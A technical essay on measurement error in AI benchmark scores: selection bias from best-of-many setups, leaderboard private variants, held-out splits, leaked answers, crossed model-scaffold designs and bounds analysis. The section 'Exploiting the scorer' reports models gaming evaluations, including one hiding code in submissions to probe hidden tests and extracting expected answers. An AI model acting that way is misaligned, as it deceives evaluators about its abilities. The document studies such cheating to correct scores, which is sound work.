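When a model solves half the tasks on a test of about 280, its score typically has 3 points of noise. With that much noise, if evaluators try one model in ten setups and an equally capable model in three, the first model's best score will be about 2.1 points higher on average.

Adding task families does not reduce this excess if the evaluators pick the highest-scoring setup separately for each family. With nine families and ten setups, the average of the nine best scores is still 4.6 points too high. If they instead use the setup with the highest average score for all nine families, the excess falls to 1.5 points, because the noise in each setup's average is only 1 point.

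Correlated noise also makes the excess smaller. All the setups usually run on the same tasks, and if those tasks happen to suit the model, every score rises together. This shared luck does not affect which setup scores highest, so it adds no selection bias. If $\rho$ is the correlation between the noise in any two scores, the excess is $c_k s\sqrt{1-\rho}$. A correlation of 0.75 halves it, and the advantage of ten setups over three drops to about 1 point.

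Picking the highest score inflates the result less when the setups differ in quality. With noise of 3 points, the higher-scoring of two equally good setups scores 1.7 points above its true level on average. If one setup is truly 10 points better, the average excess is only about 0.1. Taking the highest score is therefore fairly safe when the differences between setups are large compared with the noise.

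*The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) reports two runs of Claude Sonnet 4.6 on the same 15 customer-service tasks, with identical settings and a temperature of 0. The model scored 73% on the first run and 87% on the second, because it passed two tasks it had failed before. Its score varied by 20 points across four scaffolds, but with so few tasks, the best scaffold could easily have scored highest by luck.

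Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026), in *SOTA or Luck?*, estimated the excess in the top score on 14 public leaderboards by repeatedly resampling the tasks and ranking the entries again. The estimates ranged from 0.09 to 3.86 points, with the largest on a benchmark of only 50 tasks. On SWE-bench Verified, which has 500 tasks and 173 entries, two entries tied for the lead at 79.2%, and the estimated excess was 0.9 points. The formula would give about 5 points for 173 equally good entries with independent noise. The estimate is much smaller because most entries are clearly weaker than the leaders and all of them face the same tasks. An excess of 0.9 points still matters for claims of progress, because seven of the 13 rises in the top score in 2025 were smaller than that.

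Each entry on that leaderboard pairs a model with a scaffold, and Claude 4.5 Opus appears in three of the top seven. A reader who takes its best entry as the model's score is choosing the highest score from several setups.

Prompt tuning has the same problem. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation*, tuned prompts for eleven open-weight models on mathematics and law questions. The best prompt's score on the same questions used to choose it was on average 1 to 3 points above their reference value. Some of that difference is not error, because the reference is a weighted average over all the shortlisted prompts, which the best prompt should beat.

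### The ECI and developers' best runs

The same excess affects the ECI, which uses each model's highest score on a benchmark. Near the middle of the curve, an extra 2.1 percentage points corresponds to 0.4 ECI points on ARC-AGI and about 1 on WeirdML. If every benchmark had the same excess, the ECI would probably rise by an amount in that range. Extended thinking raised Claude Sonnet 4.5's ECI by 4.4 points, so using the highest score can correct a much larger error than it introduces. The excess matters more when comparing models with similar ECIs, such as two that differ by half a point.

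A developer who runs a benchmark ten times and publishes the best result can overstate what the model can do, and readers can't correct for this unless they know how many runs there were. Epoch AI relies on its own and other independent evaluations to limit the effect of this cherry-picking.

Most of the developer-reported benchmarks in Epoch AI's list are older tests, such as GSM8K and HellaSwag, on which cherry-picking can add little to a current model's score. A developer whose model already scores 95% has little to gain from picking its best run. Cherry-picking could matter more for models from 2023, which had more room to improve on those tests.

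Independent test scores can still exceed what a model can do, partly because Epoch AI keeps the highest when it has several. Some outside leaderboards also accept entries from the teams that built the agents, and those teams can choose which runs to submit. If a developer has optimised a model for a benchmark, the model will score high no matter who runs the test. Epoch AI concedes that the index can overestimate some models because of such optimisation.

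### Private variants on a leaderboard

On the Chatbot Arena leaderboard, users enter a prompt and vote for the better of two anonymous models' answers, and a statistical model turns the votes into ratings. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) found in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that some developers tested many unreleased variants there and could publish only the best result. They counted 27 private variants from Meta shortly before it released Llama 4, and 10 from Google between January and March 2025.

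The dispute that followed was mainly about how much this could raise a rating. Singh and colleagues simulated a family of variants and reported a gain of about 50 points from testing 20 of them, although their summary of the findings gives about 100 points from testing 10. LMArena objected in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that the size of the simulated gain depended on an arbitrary choice of how much the variants differed. LMArena put the effect at about 11 points after 50 tests with 3,000 votes.

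Part of the gain in the simulation comes from finding a better model, because some variants really are better than others. LMArena's technical note, *Feedback on Figure 7*, uses identical submissions, so its estimate includes only luck. The note also argues that helping developers find their best model is part of a benchmark's job. A rough calculation supports the note's estimate. With 3,000 votes against evenly matched opponents, the standard error of a rating is about 6 points, so the highest rating among 50 identical variants would be about 14 points too high.

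Luck can matter more when there are fewer votes. Singh and colleagues submitted two identical copies of a small model, Aya-Vision-8B, which received ratings of 1052 and 1069, with four other models between them. LMArena replied, correctly, that the confidence intervals of roughly 21 points either way overlapped. If these are 95% intervals, the standard error is about 11 points and two identical copies would differ by about 12 points on average, so the observed difference of 17 is ordinary noise, as LMArena maintained. But picking the highest of many noisy ratings still inflates the score. With the same standard error, the best of 27 identical copies would be rated about 21 points too high on average.

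If the developer releases the winning variant, that model's score should include any real advantage it has. The score is less informative about the developer's models in general, because a rival allowed only one entry could not choose among variants. The winning variant may also be better mainly at pleasing Arena's voters.

Arena's April 2026 policy, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, still lets developers test several private variants. If a tested variant is later released, its score stays preliminary until enough people have voted on it after the release. These new votes are not affected by the luck that made the variant score highest in testing, so they move its rating back towards the true value. If the old votes still count, an equal number of new ones roughly halves the overestimate.

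### Separate tasks for choosing and reporting

Evaluators can apply the same remedy to benchmarks with a fixed list of tasks by choosing the setup on one set of tasks and reporting its score on another. Luck may have raised the chosen setup's score on the first set, but that luck does not carry over to the second.

The main drawback of choosing a setup and reporting its score on separate tasks is that it requires more tasks. In a hypothetical example, evaluators have 400 tasks, ten equally good setups, and a model that solves half the tasks. If the noise is independent, a score on all 400 tasks has a standard error of 2.5 points, and the highest of the ten scores is on average almost 4 points too high. Choosing on 200 tasks and reporting on the other 200 removes this bias, but it raises the standard error to 3.5 points and makes the choice less reliable. To keep the original precision for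 both the choice and the reported score, the evaluators need another 400 tasks.

Those tasks reduce the excess more in a separate reporting set than in a larger common pool. In a common pool, the excess shrinks only with the square root of the number of tasks, so halving it takes about four times as many, as Xu and colleagues point out. In the example, a common pool of 1,600 tasks would still leave an excess of 1.9 points, while 400 tasks for choosing and 400 for reporting would leave none. Testing the winner on the reporting set adds only 400 runs to the 4,000 needed to test ten setups on 400 tasks.

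When new tasks are hard to find, evaluators can correct the score statistically. Xu and colleagues tested their correction by ranking entries on half of each benchmark's tasks and rescoring them on the other half. Across 14 benchmarks, the leader's score was off by an average of 2.4 points before the correction and 0.7 after it. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues instead split the tasks many times, choose a prompt on one part and score it on the other, and average the results. This uses the tasks more fully, but it estimates how well the procedure for choosing a prompt performs, not how well one particular prompt does.

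Selecting prompts on a small set of tasks can considerably exaggerate the gain. Lumer, Sen and colleagues (2026), in *Reflective Prompt Optimization of a Deep-Research Agent*, had a language model rewrite an agent's prompts and kept the version with the highest reward on 24 validation tasks. The reward, which runs from 0 to 1, depended on correct answers and sound citations. It rose by 0.202 on the validation tasks but by only 0.079 on 500 tasks about other topics, about three fifths less.

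Lumer and colleagues attribute the shortfall to choosing from a small sample with a noisy judge. Memorisation also seemed a likely cause, because nearly half the words in the winning prompt were answers copied from the training tasks, but they found that these answers earned no extra reward, even on the training questions they came from.

Held-out tasks also have to stay out of the final choice of agent. *Belief-Calibrated Optimization* (2026) describes testing several candidate agents on held-out tasks and choosing partly by those results, and acknowledges that readers should treat the reported score as the best of three. METR avoids this problem by choosing a scaffold on its development set and reporting only the test-set result.

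### Overfitting and leaked answers

Even without luck, a high score may not show the skill readers have in mind. A team that works on a setup for weeks may add instructions that help only with the quirks of its development tasks. METR's 2024 guidelines treat a development score well above the test score as a warning sign, particularly if the agent also fails in different ways on the two sets. Overfitting makes the development score too high, but it can also make the test score too low, because instructions written for the development tasks may hurt performance on new ones. METR therefore suggests also testing an agent fitted less closely to the development set.

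A separate test set does not help if its answers have leaked. The model may have seen them in training, find them online or receive them from the scaffold. The scaffold was the source of a leak on TAU-bench, a customer-service benchmark. Kapoor and colleagues dropped the benchmark's few-shot agent from their leaderboard after an automated search of the logs revealed that the worked examples in the agent's prompt overlapped with the test tasks. An ordinary elicitation technique had therefore exposed test answers to the model, but only under that one scaffold.

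Leaked solutions in software repair benchmarks often come from the project's history. A task gives the agent an old version of a program with a known fault. If the files also include the record of later changes, the agent can look up the repair that the programmers eventually made. Poolside, a company that develops coding models, found that all four agentic benchmarks in its *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026) could leak solutions through the project history or a web search. It removed the history before testing its models and later found no significant cheating in the runs. Scores from versions of a benchmark with and without the history are not strictly comparable, even though the versions share a name.

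A leak does not always change the score. *Do Agent Benchmarks Measure Capability?* (2026) defines inflation as the score from the shortcut minus the score from the intended skill, and notes that an exposed file does not inflate the score if the agent never opens it. Even an agent that used a leaked answer might have solved the task without it.

Anthropic corrected Claude Opus 4.6's scores on BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure information on the web, after finding that the model had solved some tasks in unintended ways. In runs where several copies of the model worked together, Anthropic found 11 such tasks. When it blocked the leaks and reran those tasks, the agents still solved eight. BrowseComp has 1,266 tasks, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 saw through an AI test, cracked the encryption*, so the score fell by only 0.24 percentage points. Marking all 11 as failures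 would have lowered it by 0.87 points. For the single-agent result, Anthropic marked three newly found cases as wrong without rerunning them, so that correction may have been too large.

### Exploiting the scorer

An agent can also attack the grading process, for example by editing the program that collects its results. To count such behaviour, evaluators have to decide which actions are cheating. *OWE-Bench* (2026), an engineering benchmark, counts an exploit attempt only if the agent carried out the action and its commands show that this was its purpose. Attempts that failed or that the agent later reversed still count, but reusing public code is allowed. Language models read every run, and people checked each case that the audit counted. The audit still lists eleven borderline cases separately.

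In June 2026, METR (2026) reported that it had detected cheating more often in OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had tested in its ReAct scaffold. METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task forbids. In one task, the model hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal information about the hidden tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that set out the expected answer. The model's estimated time horizon at a 50% success rate depended almost entirely on how METR counted the runs in which it detected cheating.

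| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's standard rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | Not reported |

Counting attempts that involved cheating as failures can understate the model's ability, because the model might have been able to solve those tasks honestly. Counting them as successes credits the model with work it did not do. Discarding them left METR with no data for several of its most informative long tasks, which is why the interval is so wide.

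METR does not regard any of the three figures as a robust measurement, and it also considers anything above 16 hours unreliable on its current tasks. The lowest estimate is roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and below Claude Mythos, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*. METR concluded that GPT-5.6 was not far ahead of the best existing models in software and research tasks, but it based this on other benchmark scores supplied by OpenAI and on the long-term trend. Closing the loopholes and rerunning the affected tasks, as Anthropic did with BrowseComp, would give more direct evidence.

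Evaluators sometimes correct spurious failures more readily than spurious successes. METR's 2024 guidelines let them fix any spurious failure. If a success looks spurious, however, they should change and rerun the task only if there is a clear bug or if new tests with people show that the task has become much easier. METR worries that someone who wants a dangerous model to pass a safety evaluation could dismiss its real successes. This caution makes sense in that setting, but it can leave some undeserved points in the score.

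### When more effort adds both kinds of points

A larger token budget lets an agent work longer on a task, which also gives it more chances to find a leaked solution. Internet access helps it do research but may also lead it to the answer key. The next table uses invented numbers to show how extra elicitation effort on software repair could turn an underestimate of the model's capability into an overestimate.

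| | Light effort | Heavy effort |
|---|---|---|
| Ceiling | 60 | 60 |
| Points from the intended skill | 40 | 56 |
| Points from leaks and exploits | 1 | 9 |
| Measured score | 41 | 65 |
| Error | −19 | +5 |

Heavy elicitation effort raises the measured score by 24 points, of which 16 reflect what the model can do. The new score is closer to the most the model can do, but it is no longer a lower bound on the model's capability.

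More elicitation effort may not always increase cheating. METR believes that the scaffold's prompts and the wording of the task can affect how often a model cheats, so a better setup might reduce it. Evaluators therefore can't tell from the amount of effort alone whether a score is too high or too low. A score is probably too low if it comes from one setup chosen in advance, with a small token budget and transcripts that people have checked. The best of many runs on an old public benchmark, by an agent with internet access, could easily be too high.

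Errors in opposite directions can cancel out in an average. If a model's software score is 5 points too high because of leaks and its hacking score is 5 points too low because of weak elicitation, the average of the two is correct even though both scores are wrong.

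## Testing how far an estimate depends on elicitation

An evaluator who sees only an average score cannot tell whether errors in the separate families have cancelled out. But one who also has the results of individual attempts and money for some extra runs can find out how far the average moves when the elicitation changes. The examples below reuse models A and B. Both scored 70 in mathematics and 65 in medical questions, but A scored 40 in software repair and B scored 56. With equal weights, A averages 58.3 and B averages 63.7.

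### Repeat the runs

The cheapest check is to run the same model on the same tasks in the same setup a second time. If the two runs disagree on $D$ of $N$ tasks, the standard error of one run's score, counting only run-to-run noise, is about

$$\frac{\sqrt{D/2}}{N}$$

A difference between two setups has to be well above this figure before it is evidence about the setups.

*The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* reported in September 2026 that rerunning Claude Sonnet 4.6 on 15 customer-service tasks with nothing changed moved its score by 0.133 on a scale from 0 to 1. Switching between the best and worst of four scaffolds moved the score by 0.200, and the same comparison for two other models gave differences of 0.200 and 0.267. The noise between identical runs was therefore of the same order as the scaffold effects.

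Two of the 15 tasks had flipped, so the formula gives a standard error of 0.067. With that much noise, the best and worst of four equally good scaffolds would differ by about 0.14 on average, so a spread of 0.200 is weak evidence of a scaffold effect. The pattern across models is slightly better evidence. The ReAct scaffold did worst with all three models, and if the scaffolds were equally good, the same one would finish last with all three in only about 1 case in 16.

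### Cross every model with several setups

If each model runs only in its own developer's scaffold, no calculation can separate the effect of the model from that of the scaffold. A *crossed design* solves this by running every model in every scaffold. Zhang and colleagues require at least two models and two scaffolds, with the same tasks, computing environment and stopping rules throughout. The table shows the percentage of 100 software-repair tasks that each combination of model and scaffold solved in their own test, averaged over two runs.

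| Model | Minimal harness | Improved harness | Full harness | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.1 | 52.5 | 56.5 | 65.5 | 58.2 |
| GPT-5.4 | 55.0 | 58.5 | 63.5 | 59.0 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 52.0 | 59.0 | 60.5 | 57.2 |
| Average | 53.2 | 58.0 | 63.2 | 58.1 |

The overall average score is 58.1. GLM-5.1 averages 0.1 points above that and the full harness averages 5.1 points above it, so if the two effects added up, GLM-5.1 would score about 63.2 in the full harness. It scored 65.5, and the extra 2.3 points are the *interaction*, the part of a score that comes from the particular pairing of model and setup.

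Doing this for all nine scores attributes 87.5% of their variance to differences between harnesses, 9.5% to the interaction and 3% to differences between models. Zhang and colleagues report that harness variance is 7.8 times model variance, but both of their quantities include the interaction. Within a single harness, the variance between models averages 2.37 squared points, and about three quarters of that is interaction. Someone reading a leaderboard with one harness would have attributed all of that variance to the models, though most of it came from how well each model suited the harness.

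The grid therefore gives no stable ranking of these models. Every pair of models changes order between some harnesses, and the six reversals in nine comparisons are the most possible with three models and three harnesses. Rerun noise is unlikely to explain this, because the two runs of each combination never differed by more than 1 point. The choice of tasks could still contribute to the reversals. If two models get different results on 20 of the 100 tasks, the standard error of the difference between their scores is about 4.5 points, which is larger than most of the leads in the table.

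The harness share also depends on which models and harnesses the evaluators choose. Zhang and colleagues picked three models that scored almost the same on a coding leaderboard, and they included a deliberately minimal harness. More varied models would have raised the model share, and three well-made harnesses would probably have lowered the harness share. A crossed design should use setups that a competent evaluator might have chosen.

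A crossed design can also show that a tie between models is not evidence of equal capability. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* includes a test in which an agent must collect records from an unreliable data service and remove duplicates. In the original scaffold, software handled the retries, the duplicates and the final submission, and seven models submitted identical data. When the models had to do those steps themselves, four still scored a perfect 1.0, one averaged 0.4 and two scored 0. The zeros partly reflect trouble submitting the records, so they are not good estimates of the best those models can do either.

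For an aggregate score, the evaluator repeats the grid in every task family and computes the average under each setup. Five models in six families need 30 evaluations with one setup and one run each, and 180 with three setups and two runs each. The model calls for the software-repair grid cost about $216, so this is affordable in some families. Where it costs too much, it is better to run every model with every setup on a random sample of tasks in each family than to do so on all the tasks in one family and not at all in the others.

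### Sweep the budget

A budget sweep needs each model's score in each family at several token budgets, ideally each double the one before. The evaluator multiplies the gain from the last doubling in each family by that family's weight, then adds the results. If the total is close to zero, more tokens would not change the average much. McFadyen and colleagues' standard for a nearly flat curve, about 0.3 points per doubling, is a reasonable guide.

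In a comparison of two models, the difference between their gains matters more than the size of either gain. Suppose the last doubling of the token budget added 3 points to A in software repair, 1 point to B, and nothing in the other families (invented numbers). Each doubling would then narrow B's lead in the average by two thirds of a point. Even if both models kept gaining at these rates, A would need eight more doublings, or 256 times the budget, to catch up, so a tight token budget would be a poor explanation for B's lead. If the last doubling had instead added 9 points to A in software repair, two more would be enough.

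A plateau in one scaffold may be below the model's ceiling, so repeating the sweep in a second scaffold makes the check much stronger. If the two curves flatten at different scores, at least one scaffold was limiting the model's performance. Flattening at the same score is some evidence that the model is near its ceiling.

### Leave out a family, then vary the weights

The next two checks use only the existing score in each family. Leaving out one family at a time gives the following results for A and B.

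| Family left out | A | B | B's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58.3 | 63.7 | 5.3 |
| Mathematics | 52.5 | 60.5 | 8.0 |
| Medical questions | 55.0 | 63.0 | 8.0 |
| Software repair | 67.5 | 67.5 | 0.0 |

Without software repair, the two models tie. This check does not show that A's setup was bad, because a real difference in skill would produce the same table. It does show that an evaluator with one spare week should spend it on A's software-repair setup, because no improvement in B's mathematics score could put A ahead.

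With a latent scale, the evaluator has to refit the scale each time they remove a benchmark, since the removal can change the estimates for every model. *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, an October 2026 study that pools nine agent benchmarks, reports such a refit. Removing CORE-Bench Hard, which asks agents to reproduce the results of scientific papers, lowered the reliability of the pooled ranking more than removing any other benchmark. CORE-Bench Hard had the most runs and separated the models most clearly, so a setup fault there would distort the ranking more than the same fault on a noisier benchmark.

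The evaluator varies the weights by setting a reasonable range for each family and recalculating the average at the extremes. The extremes are enough because a weighted average changes linearly between them. B's lead over A is 16 points multiplied by the weight of software repair. If every family must have at least 20% of the weight, the lead ranges from 3.2 to 9.6 points, and no set of weights puts A ahead.

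That result can give false confidence, because a ranking that easily passes the weight check may still reverse after better elicitation. This happens in the earlier example, where A's true ceilings average 1 point more than B's. At those ceilings the ranking depends on the weights, and B leads if software repair has more than 2.5 times the weight of mathematics. Evaluators should therefore vary the weights again after any correction for elicitation gaps.

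### Variance among tasks, models and scaffolds

The three-by-three grid above treats each combination's score as one number. With the result of every attempt, the analysis can also separate the effects of individual tasks. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* does this for the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, using 29,923 attempts at 1,117 tasks. Its equation for one benchmark gives the log-odds of success, where $p$ is the probability that a model in a given scaffold solves a given task:

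$$\log\frac{p}{1-p}=\text{base}+\text{task}+\text{model}+\text{scaffold}+(\text{task}\times\text{model})+(\text{task}\times\text{scaffold})+(\text{model}\times\text{scaffold})$$

The base is the benchmark's overall level. The next three terms allow for easier tasks, stronger models and better scaffolds. The last three are interactions, which allow for models that are unusually good at certain tasks, scaffolds that help with certain tasks, and models that suit certain scaffolds. The fit estimates how much each term varies, which is its *variance component*. The remaining variation comes from chance, but because few combinations were run more than once, it also includes any effect specific to one model in one scaffold on one task.

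In the pooled data, differences between benchmarks and between tasks account for nearly 60% of the variation in individual results, and leftover noise accounts for another 24%. Lasting differences between models account for only about 3%. This small share matters less for a model's overall score, because averaging many attempts shrinks most of the noise, although it does not shrink the model-by-scaffold interaction in the same way.

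Write $\sigma^2_M$ for the variance between models, $\sigma^2_{TM}$ for the task-by-model interaction, $\sigma^2_{MS}$ for the model-by-scaffold interaction and $\sigma^2_e$ for the leftover noise. With $n_T$ tasks and $n_S$ scaffolds, the reliability of the model ranking is

$$R=\frac{\sigma^2_M}{\sigma^2_M+\dfrac{\sigma^2_{TM}}{n_T}+\dfrac{\sigma^2_{MS}}{n_S}+\dfrac{\sigma^2_e}{n_Tn_S}}$$

$R$ is the share of the variation in models' average results that reflects lasting differences between them. It runs from 0 to 1. The formula omits the effect of a scaffold that helps every model equally, because that effect leaves their order unchanged.

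Adding tasks shrinks the two terms that contain $n_T$ but leaves $\sigma^2_{MS}/n_S$ unchanged. A model poorly suited to the scaffolds used will also do badly on new tasks, so adding tasks only measures its disadvantage more precisely. Suppose the first three variances are all 1 and the leftover noise is 3.3 (invented numbers). With 50 tasks and two scaffolds, $R$ is 0.64. Using 500 tasks raises it to 0.66, and unlimited tasks would raise it to 0.67. Keeping the 50 tasks and using six scaffolds raises it to 0.83, with less than a third of the attempts needed for 500 tasks with two scaffolds.

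The estimates for the nine benchmarks follow this pattern. The last column treats each pairing of model and scaffold as a separate product to rank.

| Benchmark | Tasks | Scaffolds | Model ranking | With unlimited tasks | Ranking of model–scaffold pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CORE-Bench Hard | 45 | 3 | 0.841 | 0.892 | 0.972 |
| SciCode | 65 | 3 | 0.811 | 0.840 | 0.975 |
| ScienceAgentBench | 102 | 2 | 0.628 | 0.683 | 0.987 |
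| TAU-bench Airline | 50 | 3 | 0.572 | 0.669 | 0.944 |
| SWE-bench Verified Mini | 50 | 2 | 0.543 | 0.552 | 0.993 |
| USACO | 307 | 2 | 0.375 | 0.377 | 0.994 |
| GAIA | 165 | 2 | 0.318 | 0.325 | 0.990 |
| AssistantBench | 33 | 2 | 0.182 | 0.210 | 0.935 |
| Online-Mind2Web | 300 | 2 | 0.148 | 0.153 | 0.974 |

All nine benchmarks rank finished agents reliably, at least for tasks like those tested, but several are little help in judging which underlying model is stronger. Even an unlimited number of tasks would raise the reliability of a model ranking by at most 0.097, with the largest gain on the airline tasks. Online-Mind2Web, which tests agents on live websites, already has 300 tasks, yet its model ranking is among the least reliable of the nine.

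The study also defines *inter-scaffold reliability*, which measures how well two scaffolds agree on the order of the models when both run the same tasks:

$$\frac{\sigma^2_M+\sigma^2_{TM}/n_T}{\sigma^2_M+\sigma^2_{TM}/n_T+\sigma^2_{MS}+\sigma^2_e/n_T}$$

The numerator is the variation shared by both scaffolds, and the denominator adds the variation specific to each. The estimates range from 0.151 on Online-Mind2Web (95% interval 0.004 to 0.577) to 0.852 on CORE-Bench Hard (0.631 to 0.947). These two intervals do not overlap, so scaffold agreement very probably differs between the two benchmarks, but the Online-Mind2Web interval is too wide to determine whether its scaffolds agree moderately or hardly at all.

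The intervals are so wide mainly because each benchmark has only two or three scaffolds, usually a general-purpose one and one or two built for that benchmark. Eleven of the 13 scaffolds each appear on only one benchmark. The results also depend on which models are tested. If all of them are about equally capable, $\sigma^2_M$ is small and any benchmark will look unreliable. Faults in a test can also be mistaken for scaffold effects. The airline data, for example, include the few-shot agent with the leaked answers and may still count as failures the ungraded runs that Liu found.

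Averaging several benchmarks makes an estimate more reliable because a model's advantage on a particular benchmark partly averages out. For the same total number of tasks, *Agent Evaluation Reliability* projects a reliability of about 0.44 from one benchmark and 0.75 from nine. But if all the benchmarks use the same scaffold, a model that works badly with it on every benchmark stays at a disadvantage. A rough calculation from the study's estimates puts the limit on reliability with a single scaffold at about 0.82, however many benchmarks the average includes.

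### Resample whole questions

Evaluators often give a model several attempts at each question, and treating those attempts as independent can overstate the evidence they provide. If a model gets ten attempts at each of 100 questions, and always solves half the questions and never solves the rest, the standard error of its average score is 5 points, because the extra attempts show nothing about how it would do on other questions. Treating the 1,000 attempts as independent would incorrectly give 1.6 points.

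*Clustered resampling* avoids this mistake. If a family has 100 questions, a computer draws 100 at random, putting each one back before the next draw, so some appear more than once and others not at all. Each time a question is drawn, all attempts at it are included, for every model and setup. The computer then recalculates the family scores, the weighted average and the difference between models. It repeats this process several thousand times, and the middle 95% of the results form an interval. For an aggregate score, it draws separately within each family so that the weights stay the same. If several questions come from one document or software project, it should draw them as a group.

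Keeping the models' results on each question together when resampling can make a comparison much more precise. Suppose one model solves 50 of 100 questions and another solves 54, and their results differ on only eight. The standard error of the 4-point difference is 2.8 points with this method, but about 7 points if each model's results are resampled separately.

The interval covers the choice of questions and the noise between attempts, but not the choice of scaffold, which stays the same in every draw. In *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, rankings based on random samples of 15 tasks per benchmark had an average rank correlation of 0.93 with the leaderboard's full overall ranking, rising to 0.98 with 30 tasks. The overall order was therefore stable when the tasks changed, even though several of the same benchmarks rank the underlying models unreliably. A resampling interval can be narrow even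 when the setup suits one model badly.

### Put bounds on the gaps

All these checks compare setups that somebody has tried. If every one of them misses the same essential tool, the scores can agree closely and still be far below the ceiling. A *bounds analysis* deals with this by asking how large the gap might be in each family and carrying that range through to the average. For a model with average measured score $\bar S$, and leaving noise aside,

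$$\bar S+\sum_f w_f\,g_f^{\min}\;\le\;\bar P^*\;\le\;\bar S+\sum_f w_f\,g_f^{\max}$$

The table applies this to A and B with invented gap ranges.

| Task family | A: measured | A: gap | A: ceiling | B: measured | B: gap | B: ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 70 | 0–12 | 70–82 | 70 | 0–8 | 70–78 |
| Medical questions | 65 | 0–6 | 65–71 | 65 | 0–6 | 65–71 |
| Software repair | 40 | 5–25 | 45–65 | 56 | 0–10 | 56–66 |
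| Average | 58.3 | 1.7–14.3 | 60.0–72.7 | 63.7 | 0–8.0 | 63.7–71.7 |

A's average ceiling could be anywhere from 11.7 points below B's to 9 points above it, so the ranking is undecided. This range allows every gap to vary independently. If the evaluator has good reason to think that A and B have equal gaps in mathematics and medical questions, only their gaps in software repair can differ, and the range narrows to between 7 points below B's and 3 points above it. The ranking is still undecided, but the evaluator now knows that more work on mathematics and medical questions cannot settle it.

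The *reversal value* is the difference in gaps at which the ranking would change. A overtakes B if A's average gap is more than 5.3 points larger than B's. If the whole difference is in one family, A's gap there must be more than 16 points larger (5.3 divided by the family's weight of one third). Under the ranges in the table, A's gap can exceed B's by at most 12 points in mathematics and 6 in medical questions, so only software repair could reverse the ranking by itself.

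A reader can calculate the reversal value from published scores and weights, without estimating any gap, and then judge whether a difference of that size is plausible. In the software-repair grid, a harness upgrade helped GLM-5.1 by only 4.5 points more than it helped the other two models. But in the GAIA study, the choice of scaffold made 22 points more difference to Claude Opus 4.7's score than to GPT-5.5's on the harder questions. A 16-point difference is therefore possible, but it would take a serious mismatch between A and its setup.

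Measured scores also contain noise, so the evaluator can widen the bounds by the resampling interval. Scores sometimes include undeserved points as well. If leaked solutions might have added up to 5 points to A's software score, the lower bound on A's software ceiling falls from 45 to 40.

### Where the gap ranges come from

The lower end of a range can be based on measurement. If a better setup within the budget scores 45 in software repair, on tasks that weren't used to choose it, A's gap is at least 5 points. Evaluators can get such figures for every model and family from a crossed design or from a short burst of extra elicitation on a random sample of tasks.

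The upper end of the gap is harder to estimate, because no experiment can show that a better setup does not exist. One method is to read the failed runs and count every failure that a reasonable fix might remove. If A failed 60 of 100 software tasks and 25 of those failures look fixable, 25 points is a defensible upper limit. A second method is to take the largest gain that anyone has achieved with a similar model on similar tasks, and a third is to extend a budget curve that is still rising. All three involve judgement and can miss improvements that nobody has thought of. The only certain limit is the maximum score, so A's gap in software repair could be as large as 60 points.

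If the ranges are guesses, the conclusion is also a guess. Suppose a more confident analyst gives A's gaps as 0–4, 0–3 and 5–8. A's average ceiling is then at most 63.3, just below B's minimum of 63.7, so the analyst can conclude that B is stronger without running any new tests. Analysts should therefore report the reversal value with the result and show how the result changes under wider ranges.

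The limits are not confidence intervals. The analysis gives no reason to think a gap near the middle of a range is more likely than one near the end, so the midpoints in the table, which would put B ahead by 1.3 points, are not best estimates. An analyst could assign probabilities to the gaps and calculate the chance that A leads, which would be useful if the probabilities came from repeated experience with similar models. Otherwise, a figure such as 43% would only restate the analyst's assumptions with unwarranted precision.

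### What a report must disclose

Others can repeat these analyses only if the report supplies the inputs.

| Analysis | What the report needs to give |
|---|---|
| Repeat runs and resampling | The result of every attempt, labelled by question, model, setup and run |
| Crossed design | Every setup tried with each model, including discarded ones, and the rule for choosing among them |
| Budget sweep | Limits on tokens, steps and time, the method of counting tokens, and scores at smaller budgets |
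| Leaving out families and varying weights | The score, weight and any rescaling for each family |
| Bounds | The gap range for each model and family, with the evidence for both ends |

Zhang and colleagues propose documenting the setup in a "Harness Card" with headings for execution, tools, context, scheduling, observability, verification and governance. Under these headings, evaluators describe details such as time limits, tool descriptions, error messages, how the harness shortens long histories, when it retries, what it logs, how it checks an answer and what the agent has permission to do. The entry for their full harness includes limits of 50 steps, 120 seconds per step and 32,000 tokens of context. With this much detail, another team can rebuild the setup or find the feature that explains a difference in scores.

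A report on elicitation should also describe effort, which the card has no entry for. Evaluators should report the engineering hours they spent on each model in each family, any fine-tuning, the kind of access they had, and how many failed runs they read and corrected. A project total is not enough, because spending 10 hours on each of ten families can leave very different gaps from spending 91 hours on one family and one hour on each of the other nine, though both total 100 hours.

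A report should also list the checks that nobody ran. The audit cards in *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* mark each item "pass", "fail" or "not probed", so a skipped check never counts as a pass. Evaluators who keep their test questions private can still publish enough for resampling, which requires only a code number for each question and the outcome of each attempt.

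## Whether levels, rankings and trends survive a change of setup

People use an aggregate score to judge how capable a model is, to rank models, or to track progress over time. A change of setup can make the score unreliable for one of these uses but not another. If $\bar g$ is a model's average elicitation gap and we ignore noise, the errors are as follows.

| Use | Error from the gaps | What the use requires |
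|---|---|---|
| Level of model A | $-\bar g(A)$ | A small gap |
| Lead of A over B | $-[\bar g(A)-\bar g(B)]$ | Similar gaps across models |
| Yearly progress between models released $t$ years apart | $-[\bar g(\text{new})-\bar g(\text{old})]/t$ | A stable gap over time |

If every model ever tested scored the same number of points below what it could reach with better elicitation, the levels would be wrong, but the rankings and trends would still be right. How small or similar these gaps must be depends on the decision the scores are used for. A 4-point gap doesn't matter when a model scores 20 points below a safety threshold, but it does when the model scores 3 points below, because better elicitation would put it over the threshold.

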